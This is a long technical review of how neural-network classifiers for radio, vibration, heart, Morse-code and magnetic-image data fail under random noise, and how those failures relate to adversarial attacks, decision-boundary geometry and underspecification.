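Modulation is the way a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave, for example by varying its strength, frequency or phase. In *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, Jafarigol, Alaghband and colleagues (2025) retrained nine published networks to recognise 11 types of modulation. They used RadioML 2016, a synthetic dataset, and both the training and test signals covered its full range of SNRs, from −20 to 18 decibels.

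Between −20 and −12 decibels, all nine networks had an accuracy below 30%, compared with 9% for guessing. Accuracy rose slowly up to 0 decibels, then steeply, and levelled off above 6. The dataset has no noise-free signals, so these results can't be compared with accuracy on clean signals. The best network, MCLDNN, averaged 60% over all noise levels. It combines convolutional layers with layers that process the samples in order.

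Noise in the test signals explains only part of these low averages. One network, CLDNN, recognised almost no GFSK signals at any SNR, even at 18 decibels.

Some of the errors on weak signals were also avoidable. In *BR-FiLM* (2026), MCLDNN averaged 37.1% accuracy at low SNR, while a network that also receives the SNR as an input averaged 46.4%. *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 62.6% on a later RadioML dataset. Its model includes a residual shrinkage network, which suppresses noise by shrinking small values inside its residual blocks.

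Jafarigol and colleagues also varied the noise in MCLDNN's training signals. Training only on signals of 0 decibels or more gave the highest accuracy on strong signals, but the highest average accuracy, 63%, came from a mixture of noise levels that left out the noisiest signals, those at −20 decibels.

### Vibrations from damaged bearings

A damaged ball bearing knocks each time a ball passes the damaged spot, and a sensor on the machine can pick up the vibration. Many studies use Case Western Reserve University's recordings of artificially damaged bearings. Several networks trained with noise do well on these recordings even when the noise is stronger than the signal.

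Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AttenResNet18*, trained an 18-layer residual network with additional attention layers, which relate distant parts of a signal to each other. They added Gaussian noise to the training signals at SNRs between 0 and 20 decibels. On bearings running under a different load, the network's accuracy was 100% without noise and at every tested level down to 0 decibels. It was 99.2% at −2 decibels and 97.0% at −4 decibels, where the noise has 2.5 times the power of the signal. Both levels were noisier than any used in training.

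Smaller convolutional networks also declined gradually. In *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Ding and Jia (2026) trained each network separately for each noise level, with random noise in the training signals. A plain network's accuracy fell from 96.0% on clean signals to 85.3% at −4 decibels. Their own design, which adds filters of several widths and a branch that processes the signal's frequencies, fell from 99.8% to 92.5%. A residual shrinkage network reached 84.9% at −4 decibels.

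In this test, Ding and Jia's network made 89 mistakes at −4 decibels, 41 of which confused one particular outer-ring fault with one particular ball fault. The network's errors were ordinary, whereas the device classifier gave nearly all its inputs the same label.

*Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Bearings Using Denoising Multi-Channel Mixture of CNN* reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 was about 50% accurate on the Case Western recordings at −6 decibels, compared with 91.8% for the network the paper proposes. The paper doesn't make clear whether the training signals contained noise, so the difference in design may not explain the whole gap.

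High scores on these recordings without added noise also call for some caution. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) reports that the dataset contains only one pair of healthy bearings, so the same bearing can easily end up in both the training and test data.

A different set of bearing recordings, from Jilin University, produced a collapse much like that of the device classifier. *RS-SCBiGRU* compares networks trained on very few samples and adds Gaussian noise only to the test signals. Two of them had similar scores on clean recordings made under a different load from the training data. MSCNN, a convolutional network with filters of several sizes, averaged 77.7%, and RNN-WDCNN, which combines recurrent and convolutional layers, averaged 75.0%. In noise, they were far apart:

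| SNR (decibels) | MSCNN accuracy | RNN-WDCNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.9% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 13.7% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 81.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 71.8% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 58.2% |

At 0 and 2 decibels, MSCNN had an accuracy of 10.00% and a macro F1-score of 0.0182. A model that gave every input the same label would get exactly these scores on ten classes of equal size. However, the paper lists only seven bearing conditions for this dataset, and with seven equal classes such a model would be right 14.3% of the time. The paper must be leaving out some detail of the test set or the scoring, but the most likely explanation is still that MSCNN gave every input the same label.

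### Heart and brain recordings

Training without added noise doesn't always lead to a collapse. *TRACE* (2026) tests several networks on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The largest collection, PTB-XL, provided 20,008 recordings in five diagnostic categories. The networks were trained on signals without added noise, then tested on signals with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.2). Each channel has a standard deviation of 1, so the SNR is 14 decibels.

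Noise barely lowered the macro F1-score of a one-dimensional residual network, which was 0.722 on clean recordings and 0.718 on noisy ones. On two smaller collections, the score fell from 0.563 to 0.543 and from 0.646 to 0.636. Inception1D, a convolutional network, fell from 0.610 to 0.479 on the first of these smaller collections, although it scored higher than the residual network on the clean recordings there.

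If Jha and colleagues normalized their spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1, the noise in this test was between their two lower levels, σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, where the device classifier's F1-scores were 0.95 and 0.41, respectively. In that case, the electrocardiogram network was probably more tolerant of noise than the device classifier. But *TRACE* uses only one noise level, so the electrocardiogram network might still collapse at σ = 0.5.

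The same network also failed badly when tested with a slow wave, with one cycle every five seconds, that imitated the drift breathing causes in an electrocardiogram. Its score on PTB-XL fell from 0.722 to 0.304. The drift had 12.5 times the power of the Gaussian noise, so the two results don't compare disturbances of equal strength. The networks also couldn't have learned to ignore such waves, because a filter removed them from the training recordings. The test added the drift after this filter, which would remove most of it in normal use.

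Drift also revealed differences between networks that performed about the same on clean data. *TRACE* reports three training runs of each network, and for Inception1D on PTB-XL, the standard deviation between runs was 0.001 on clean recordings but 0.103 under drift. A single trained network, such as the one in the device experiment, may therefore not represent how its design usually behaves.

Accuracy also declined gently in a test with several noise levels. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), a system that classifies single heartbeats, kept essentially the same accuracy under Gaussian noise at signal-to-noise ratios down to 12 decibels. At 6 decibels, it lost some accuracy, mainly on rare kinds of beat and on one kind that it recognises by shape. Noise at that level hides the smaller waves of a heartbeat but leaves the large central spike visible.

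Noise reduced accuracy even less on brain recordings. *Chaotic Dynamics-Regulated Topological Learning for Patient-Specific Preictal State Identification* (2026) describes a method for recognising the state that precedes an epileptic seizure. Its accuracy was 95.6% on clean recordings and 94.8% at 0 decibels.

### Morse code and magnetic images

Networks trained on the same clean images can differ widely in accuracy on noisy ones. In *Noise Adaption Network for Morse Code Image Classification*, Wang, Leng and Xu (2024) drew the dots and dashes of the 26 letters as circles and rectangles. They trained seven standard networks on clean images and tested them on images with Gaussian noise, uniform noise (every value within a range is equally likely) or salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turn black or white). The table shows the accuracy of the four networks for which they also report accuracy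 on clean images.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Uniform | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 97.3% | 62.7% | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 98.8% | 80.4% | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 76.9% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| VGG16 | 92.3% | 90.4% | 79.2% | 85.4% |

The two networks with the best clean scores did worst under uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Across all seven networks, accuracy under uniform noise ranged from 4.2% for ShuffleNetV2, about the level of guessing, to 87.3% for VGG13. The letters were still legible, since VGG13 classified most of them correctly. A network that Wang and colleagues built with a noise-removal stage reached 96.9%.

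The test set had ten images per letter, or 260 for each kind of noise, so an accuracy of 87% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That margin is too wide to rank the better networks reliably, but the gap between 7% and 87% is far too large to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues don't state how strong any of the noise was, so the table doesn't show which kind is most harmful. They also don't say whether the uniform noise had a mean of zero. If all its values were positive, it would have brightened the whole image as well as making it grainy.

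Even very weak noise can cause this collapse. *Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures* (2026) uses a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, to mark defects in magnetic materials. It measures success by the Dice score, the F1-score for defect pixels. On one type of image with added Gaussian noise of variance 0.0001 (σ = 0.01), a network trained on clean images scored about 0.05, while one trained with matching noise scored about 0.85.

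Under much stronger noise, with a variance of 0.01 or more, both kinds of network deteriorated. Those trained on clean images tended to mark almost every pixel as a defect, while those trained with strong noise more often marked almost none.

### What the collapses have in common

In most of the steep collapses, many of the noisy inputs still contained enough information to be classified. Other networks recognized the Morse letters, identified the Jilin bearing faults and detected the magnetic defects at the same noise levels. The radio transmitters are the main exception, since no classifier in that comparison did well at 0 decibels.

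The failing networks also tended to overuse a few labels, most clearly MSCNN and the U-Net. The Morse results fit this pattern. Under uniform noise, ShuffleNetV2 had a macro F1-score of 0.016, less than half its accuracy of 0.042, whereas random guesses spread evenly over the 26 letters would give a macro F1-score close to their accuracy.

It is harder to say which kinds of signal are most vulnerable, because the noise levels aren't directly comparable. The SNR doesn't account for how many values a network can combine. An electrocardiogram in *TRACE* has 60,000 values and a bearing signal in Ding and Jia's test has 1,024, so the same SNR leaves more evidence in the electrocardiogram if the useful pattern is spread throughout. The SNR also doesn't show how much of the signal's power separates the classes, which is very little for transmitters of the same model. In the device, Morse and magnetic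 experiments, the noise was in images rather than in a raw signal.

The number of classes also affects how an accuracy should be interpreted. With ten bearing conditions, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing, but with 26 letters it is more than twice the level expected from guessing. Macro F1-scores for electrocardiograms aren't directly comparable with either accuracy, because one recording can belong to several diagnostic categories at once.

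Training data may explain much of the remaining difference. The clearest collapses occurred in networks trained without added noise, but the electrocardiogram networks were also trained without it. Their training recordings came from many patients and probably contained natural noise from muscles and electrodes. The device classifier had more training examples, 30,240 compared with about 16,000 for PTB-XL, but they all came from 36 recordings made in one shielded room. Variety in the training data may therefore matter more than quantity. None of these studies tests this directly, because their tasks, networks and noise levels also differ.

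## How does failure under random noise differ from an adversarial attack?

Random noise and adversarial attacks both cause errors by moving an input to a place where the classifier is wrong. An attacker searches for the shortest such move, while random noise moves the input in a direction that doesn't depend on the classifier. The two kinds of failure are closely linked in many image classifiers, but not in the 18-device network, which gave nearly every noisy input the same wrong label.

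### One error set, two measurements

Ford and colleagues describe both weaknesses with the error set, the set of all inputs the classifier gets wrong. An image's error rate in noise, μ, is the share of its copies with random Gaussian noise added that fall in the error set. The length of the shortest successful attack, d, is the distance from the clean image to the nearest point in the error set. A classifier is robust to noise if μ is small for typical images, and robust to attacks of length ε if d is greater than ε for most images.

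The failure rate under random noise measures how much of the space around an image the network misclassifies, while an adversarial attack measures the distance d from the image to the nearest error. A thin region of errors right beside the image makes d tiny, even if random noise almost never lands in it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained networks. They consider the noise measure more practical because many applications only need to keep the risk of error below an acceptable level.

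### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, μ and d determine each other. A flat boundary divides all possible images into a correct side and a wrong side, so only movement straight towards the boundary matters. The part of the noise that points in this one direction is a single bell-curve value with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A noisy copy is wrong if this value exceeds d, which gives

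μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

Ford and colleagues describe a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the original image. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the noise typically has a length of 5.54. An attack can therefore be more than 20 times shorter than noise that leaves the label correct 99% of the time. If the input had only three values, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, and the nearest error would still be 0.23 away. Extra pixels make the noise longer, but nearly all the added length runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the label.

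### How much longer must random noise be?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must typically be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial attack to change a label, where n is the number of input values. This is because only about 1/√n of a random vector's length lies along any one direction. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is about 388. Rusak and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 withstood noise with a median length of 39.0 on photographs, so by this rule the shortest attack would have a length of roughly 0.1.

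Fawzi and colleagues also studied disturbances that are only partly random. If an attacker can use only m of the n possible directions, picked at random, the shortest successful attack is √(n/m) times as long as an unrestricted one. With 1% of the directions, it is only ten times as long, so even a limited choice of direction removes most of the protection that randomness gives. In tests on four image networks, with m between n/100 and n, the average length was within 10% of this prediction. In one demonstration, they added shifted copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", too faint to see, to a photograph, and the network labelled the result "Pineapple".

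The rule holds for a curved boundary only if the curve is very slight. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by finding, at each point on the boundary, the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They define the curvature as the inverse of the radius of the smallest of these balls. For noise in a single random direction, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 5n times the distance d, where n is the number of input values. With 150,528 input values, that is more than 750,000 times d.

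The requirement is so strict because noise of length √n × d runs almost parallel to the boundary. Over that length, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from a flat one by about (√n × d)²/2R = nd²/2R. This is small compared with d only if R is much larger than nd/2. An attack travels such a short distance that the curvature barely affects it.

Fawzi and colleagues supported their assumption with two-dimensional slices in which the boundaries looked nearly flat, except where several classes met. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature directly in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. At every point they measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved much less in random directions than in the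 directions that attacks use, which fits the √n rule. But these measurements come from boundary points close to clean images, and strong noise moves an image dozens of times farther.

Paiton and colleagues also searched for attacks in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions around each image. The distance to the decision boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, so the nearest error is not isolated.

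### Errors close to noisy images

The linear formula needs a flat boundary, but a similar result for noisy copies holds for any classifier. Among all error sets that contain a given share μ of the noisy copies, the one that stays farthest from the others is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest fence. For an error rate below one half, it implies that

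median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If 1% of the noisy copies are wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. Lowering the error rate raises this bound only slowly. Ford and colleagues calculate that at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the median distance to the nearest error could exceed 5.

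The inequality does not limit how far the clean image can be from the nearest error. For example, if the errors were all the images more than 5.71 away from a clean 32 × 32 image, about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would be errors, because the length of the noise stays close to 5.54. Most copies would be within 0.2 of an error, as the inequality requires, but an attack on the clean image would have to be longer than 5.71 to succeed. If the boundary were flat and the error rate the same, the nearest error would be only 0.23 away from the clean image.

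### Comparing noise and attacks on real networks

Ford and colleagues tested how far real networks depart from the linear case, using several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss. The errors they found were mostly about as near as the linear formula would suggest from the failures in noise.

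The classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The noise had a length of about 31. When the attack could target any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024. The distance predicted from the rate of one wrong label can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

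Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric bound by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. In all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the largest that the bound allows. An attack algorithm can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

One exception was an MNIST digit classifier trained on adversarial examples. It resisted small attacks, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under noise that blackens random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the threshold the network learned to apply to each pixel, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

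### Apparent stability

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied networks that resist large random disturbances but misclassify images after small adversarial attacks, which they call the "paradox of apparent stability". They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class tasks, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a convolutional network for each. For every image they attacked successfully, they then tried 2,000 random disturbances, up to ten times as large as the attack.

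In the version published in 2024, Sutton and colleagues report that attacks succeeded on 90% of test images in a typical task. Only 0.17% of these images failed under any of the 2,000 random disturbances twice as long as the attack. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, attacks succeeded on 94.2% of images, and only 2.5% of those failed under random disturbances ten times as long as the attack.

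Most disturbances did not cause an error, even in the images that counted as failures. One cat image failed under 4.15% of the disturbances and one aeroplane image under 0.2%.

Sutton and colleagues explain the pattern with a flat boundary at distance d and random disturbances drawn evenly from a ball of radius r. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

For a 32 × 32 colour image and a radius ten times d, that is about one in ten million. Thousands of random trials would almost certainly miss a weakness that an attacker could find with one calculation.

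The measured failures at ten times the length were far more common than this, most likely because the attack searched along only one direction per image and so overestimated the distance to the nearest error. For the cat image, the linear formula predicts an error at about a third of the length of the attack the team found.

A gap between the classes also helps to hide the weakness. In another model, Sutton and colleagues drew two classes from two half-balls with their flat faces towards each other. With a fixed gap between the faces, the chance that a random disturbance causes an error shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the faces touch, many points are so close to the boundary that the chance stays well above zero.

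These results assume that the total length of the disturbance stays fixed as n grows. Sensor noise usually has a fixed σ per value, so its length grows with √n. The error rate at a flat boundary is then Φ(−d/σ), which doesn't fall as n grows. The strongest noise in the device experiment was about 194 long. If the nearest error was 0.1 away, as the √n rule suggests for photographs, the noise was nearly 2,000 times as long as the shortest attack. Apparent stability offers no protection at that ratio, because 42% of the noisy copies would cross even a flat boundary.

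### Why the device collapse is different

In a linear classifier with 18 classes whose weights are arranged symmetrically, extremely strong noise makes every label equally likely and reduces accuracy to chance, about 5.6%. The device network's 4% is only slightly lower. But a linear classifier can't assign the same wrong label to most noisy copies of an input it classifies correctly without noise.

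Suppose that every class has a linear score, and let g(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of one particular wrong class. For a correctly classified input x, g(x) is positive. Let z be the noise, with z and −z equally likely. The proof takes three steps:

1. Because the scores are linear, g(x + z) + g(x − z) = 2g(x), which is positive.
2. At least one of g(x + z) and g(x − z) must therefore be positive, so the wrong label can go to x + z or to x − z, but never to both.
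3. Since z and −z are equally likely, the wrong label gets at most half of the noisy copies, and Gaussian noise makes it fewer than half, because some draws are too weak to change the label with either sign.

The bound holds for any number of classes and any σ. It also holds approximately for a ResNet-50 in very weak noise. The network's convolutions, rectifiers and pooling steps make the scores exactly linear within a small region around nearly every input, and weak noise seldom moves the input out of that region.

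The device network far exceeded the bound. At σ = 0.5, it gave label 17 to at least 90% (about 11,000) of the 12,240 images from the other 17 devices. A linear classifier would be expected to give that label to fewer than 6,120 of them. If each image had its own noise, chance would shift that count by only about 55 images in either direction.

Such a collapse requires opposite disturbances to have the same effect. If a wrong label gets 90% of the noisy copies, then for at least 80% of the draws, both x + z and x − z must get that label. This can't happen for any draw if the boundary is flat. The error set must lie on both sides of the clean image, much as it does in the sphere example.

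The most plausible explanation is that the network's response shifts systematically, so that noise of either sign raises the score of class 17 relative to the correct class. This is an inference from the rounded scores that Jha and colleagues published. Adding each noise pattern to an image and, separately, subtracting it would test this directly.

If the software clipped the noisy images, the clipping may have introduced part of the shift before the network's first layer. With clipping, z and −z no longer change the image by equal and opposite amounts, so the proof doesn't apply.

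The evidence for a shift is much weaker at lower noise levels. At σ = 0.25, the most common label went to about 35% of the images from other devices, and at σ = 0.1 it went to about 4%. Neither figure violates the bound, although the bound may not have held for individual devices.

### What one failure implies about the other

Errors under random noise are good evidence that a network is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, even a small error rate under noise means that there is an error close to the clean image. If it isn't, the isoperimetric inequality still implies that there are errors close to typical noisy images, which are the inputs a working sensor produces. Ford and colleagues found this link useful for checking claims of security. They tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy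 under Gaussian noise.

This reasoning is weaker for the device network at σ = 0.5. Once the error rate exceeds one half, the inequality gives a median distance of zero because most noisy copies are already wrong, but the clean images could still be far from any error. The result at σ = 0.1 is more informative, because accuracy was about 95% and the errors were not yet dominated by a shift that breaks the bound. For an image with an error rate of 5%, a flat boundary would be 0.16 away, while the noise had a length of about 39. The device network was therefore probably vulnerable to small attacks too, but Jha and colleagues tested it only with Gaussian noise.

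Vulnerability to adversarial attacks is poor evidence of vulnerability to random noise. Nearly all the networks that Sutton and colleagues studied were easy to attack, but most images kept their classification under random perturbations several times as large as the adversarial ones.

A network that resists all attacks up to a certain length is guaranteed to resist random noise only up to that same length. If a 224 × 224 colour image has no error within a distance of 1, the guarantee covers noise up to about σ = 0.0026, which is too weak to see. In practice, the benefit usually extends further. Zhang and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples generally improved resistance to both attacks and random disturbances, while training aimed at random disturbances reduced resistance to attacks. The MNIST network is an exception to the first pattern.

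A classifier that does well in noise can also be converted into one that resists attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) does this by labeling many noisy copies of the input and returning the most common label. With two classes, if a share p of the copies gets the correct label, no attack shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, the same as in the linear case. The guarantee applies only to the most common label, so a shorter attack may still succeed against the original network.

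Sutton and colleagues object that such methods would need exponentially many noisy copies in high dimensions to find one that fails, but their calculation assumes noise of fixed total length. Smoothing instead fixes σ, so the share of copies that fail near a flat boundary depends on d/σ, not on the number of pixels. A few thousand copies can estimate that share well unless d is several times σ.

Voting would not make the device classifier accurate at σ = 0.5. The classifier gave the label 17 to at least 90% of the images from other devices, so that label would probably win the vote for at least four in five of them.

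### When nobody chooses the disturbance

An attacker must find a direction of change that causes an error, for example by using the network's weights or testing many inputs, and must control the input well enough to apply that change precisely. The attacker can then choose when to attack, whom to target and sometimes which wrong label the network gives. If a system faces such an attacker, the distance from an input to the nearest error matters even if random noise would never reach that error.

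The error rate matters more when there is no attacker. A monitor that classifies consecutive half-second recordings makes 172,800 decisions a day. If noise causes an error once in ten million decisions, the monitor makes a mistake about once every two months. If noise causes the collapse in accuracy seen in the device experiment, the monitor is wrong 96% of the time for as long as the noise lasts.

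Repeating the measurement helps against occasional errors, because fresh noise will probably give the correct label. It doesn't help against a systematic shift if the monitor only counts labels. Averaging the spectrograms and classifying the result would work better, if the device is steady and the noise is independent each time. Averaging 25 spectrograms would reduce σ from 0.5 to 0.1, where the device network still had an F1-score of 0.95.

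A systematic shift also helps unskilled attackers. They can hide a device from such a monitor with a strong enough source of noise, without knowing anything about the network or precisely controlling its input.

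## Why can a perfect test score hide the weakness?

A test on clean examples shows which label a classifier gives each example, but not how it arrived at that label. Many different rules can give the same labels to every clean example but different labels once noise is added. A small made-up problem shows how large the difference can be.

### One pixel or a hundred

In a simple example, images of 100 pixels belong to two classes. Every pixel is 0.2 above mid-grey in class A and 0.2 below it in class B. One classifier checks a single pixel and labels the image "A" if that pixel is brighter than mid-grey. Another averages all 100 pixels and applies the same rule to the average. Both classifiers label every clean image correctly.

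With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the single-pixel classifier makes a mistake whenever the noise moves its pixel by more than 0.2 in the wrong direction. This threshold is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations, so the probability of a mistake is Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.34.

The average has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so a shift of 0.2 is 4 standard deviations and has a probability of Φ(−4) = 0.00003. The classifier that uses the average is therefore wrong on 0.003% of noisy images, compared with 34% for the other, but both would get the same score on any clean test, however large.

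The two classifiers can also have the same training loss. Suppose the single-pixel classifier multiplies its pixel's distance from mid-grey by 25 to get the difference between the two logits. On a clean image, this difference is 25 × 0.2 = 5. The averaging classifier also reaches 5 if it gives each of the 100 pixels a weight of 0.25. Both then have a loss of ln(1 + e^(−5)) ≈ 0.007 on every clean image.

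Single-pixel and averaging classifiers no longer tie when the training images contain noise. At σ = 0.5, the best single-pixel classifier has an average loss of about 0.62, barely below the 0.69 from guessing, while the best averaging classifier has an average loss of about 0.0001.

In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) derived that a very wide, fully connected network trained with very heavy noise acts mainly as a nearest-class-mean classifier, which picks the class whose average training image is most similar to the input. In the 100-pixel problem, this amounts to averaging all the pixels. They also trained small networks on MNIST digits with 75% of the pixels replaced by random values, and these networks still labelled 80% to 90% of clean digits correctly.

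### Why clean training can settle for less

In the 100-pixel problem, even training without noise would probably produce a classifier that comes close to averaging the pixels. The pixels are equally informative, so each training step changes all 100 weights of a linear classifier by the same amount. If the weights start at random values with a standard deviation of 0.1, their initial differences remain, but these differences raise the error rate at σ = 0.5 to only about 0.01%.

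Networks are more likely to rely on a few features when some are easier to learn than others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows this with artificial data in which either of two inputs is enough to determine the class. A single threshold on the first input separates the classes, while the second input needs two thresholds because one class lies between two bands of the other. The paper proves that ordinary training makes a network rely only on the first input. In its experiments, shuffling the simple input between examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the complex inputs had no effect.

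*Gradient Starvation* (2020) traces this behaviour to the loss. A training example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the score of the correct class. Once a single feature has brought that score close to 1, the network can learn little about other features from that example. In the device network, the score rose from about 0.07 to 0.95 during training, so the influence of a typical example shrank about 19-fold.

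The paper demonstrates the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. The network used both coordinates until a slight shift of the points made one coordinate sufficient. It then ignored the other coordinate and placed its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, batch normalization and a different architecture didn't help, but a penalty on large logits did, which supports the explanation. Ignoring weaker features can also prevent overfitting when the training and test data share a dominant feature. Clean test data usually shares that feature with the training data, so test accuracy doesn't reveal that the network has ignored the weaker ones.

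Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in photographs. They used a ResNet-50 to turn photographs from ten classes into lists of 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network on these lists, which reached 79.5% accuracy. They then mixed the lists of pairs of photographs, taking 10 directions in the 2,048-dimensional space from the first photograph and everything else from the second. The network gave the first photograph's label 75.9% of the time and the second's 9.3% of the time, about what chance would give.

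A second network trained only on the part that the first network ignored also did well, so that part was informative. Averaging the logits of these two networks gave much better accuracy under Gaussian noise than averaging the logits of two networks trained in the usual way. This is direct evidence that relying on few features makes a classifier more vulnerable to random noise, although Morwani and colleagues added the noise to the 2,048 numbers, not to the photographs.

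A network can also fail to find a good solution because it has too little data. This may be why Sheets and colleagues' network did so much worse on raw samples than on spectra. They note that a deep network could learn the Fourier transform by itself with enough data, but theirs had only about 3.7 seconds of training data per device.

### Sixteen copies of the device classifier

Grimes and colleagues had evidence in 2020 that the device recordings allow many different solutions. Their ResNet-18 scored close to 100% on the 18 devices and a background class, which did not surprise them because most of the classes are visibly different.

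Grimes and colleagues then retrained the network 16 times on new random selections of spectrograms from the same recordings. For each retrained network, they used LIME to map the parts of the spectrogram that supported the label "Wii U" (a game console). The maps differed considerably, although nearly all the networks were more than 95% accurate. They concluded that the networks used different subsets of the console's features, and that many subsets were enough because the classes are so easy to tell apart.

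When Grimes and colleagues reduced the maps to a single frequency axis, the most important frequency bands were still largely the same across copies. The maps differed mainly in the importance of frequencies where the console has no visible feature. These differences did not appear to affect the copies' accuracy, and some may come from LIME, which divides the image into patches that don't match the bands exactly.

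Relying on empty frequencies does little harm on clean recordings, because those parts of the spectrogram barely change. Noise in those frequencies adds random values to the scores. The copies may therefore have differed in how well they tolerated noise, but Grimes and colleagues didn't test this.

### Equal scores and unequal robustness

Underspecification means that many different networks can fit the training data and get equally good test scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares 50 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict their ranking on the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C. In the same paper, identically trained networks that examine photographs of the retina performed similarly on the camera types in their training data but differently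 on a new camera.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured a much larger difference in resistance to attacks. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. A verification program then tried to prove, for each of 100 test images, that no change of up to 0.007 per pixel could change the network's prediction. It succeeded for 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 29 percentage points, compared with 0.06 points for test accuracy.

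These figures describe the worst possible change to an image, so the spread under random noise could be much smaller. The program also had only five minutes per image, so it may have failed on some images because it ran out of time to finish the proof.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if copies of the same design can differ significantly by chance, comparing a single network of each design gives weaker evidence about the designs themselves. Jha and colleagues appear to have compared just one ordinary residual network with one stochastic one, although the gap they found is probably too large to be due to chance.

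### Features of the recording session

A test can also hide a weakness when its examples are too similar to the training examples. In the Flaming Moe data, each recording contains one device. Anything that stays constant during a recording and differs between recordings can therefore identify the device as well as its own emissions. This could be a faint tone from other equipment on the same circuit, or a slight difference in the background level.

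Such a feature is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the available data but not in later use. Grimes and colleagues cite the well-known example of a network that told wolves from dogs by the backgrounds of the photographs and performed poorly in practice. They warn that a similar problem can arise if engineers can record a device in only one place with a fixed background.

Shortcuts still work when the training and test images come from the same recording session (one continuous capture with fixed equipment and surroundings), so a model that relies on them can score well. If Jha and colleagues chose their test images at random, about 91% of the test images had at least one direct neighbour in the training set. With 30% of the images used for testing, the chance that both neighbours were also test images is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

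Grimes and colleagues were more careful, taking training spectrograms from an earlier part of each device's data and validation spectrograms from a later part, with no samples in common. But both parts came from the same recordings, so a constant background tone would have helped the network on both.

The dataset allows a simple check for such features, because it also contains recordings made while each device was off. If a network could tell which device an "off" recording came from, the recordings must contain something that identifies the session. Grimes and colleagues used only the fluorescent light's "off" recordings, as their background class, so their results don't show whether a network can do this.

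### The same devices in a later session

Sheets and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses between sessions, using the two non-consecutive sessions recorded for each of the 18 devices. Their data may come from a different sensor than Jha and colleagues' data, so the size of the effect might differ between the two experiments.

As in their other tests, they added white noise 10 or 15 times as strong as the signal before computing the spectra. Each spectrum uses 131,072 samples, so 3.7 seconds of training data per device gives only about 56 spectra, compared with Jha and colleagues' 1,680 training images per device.

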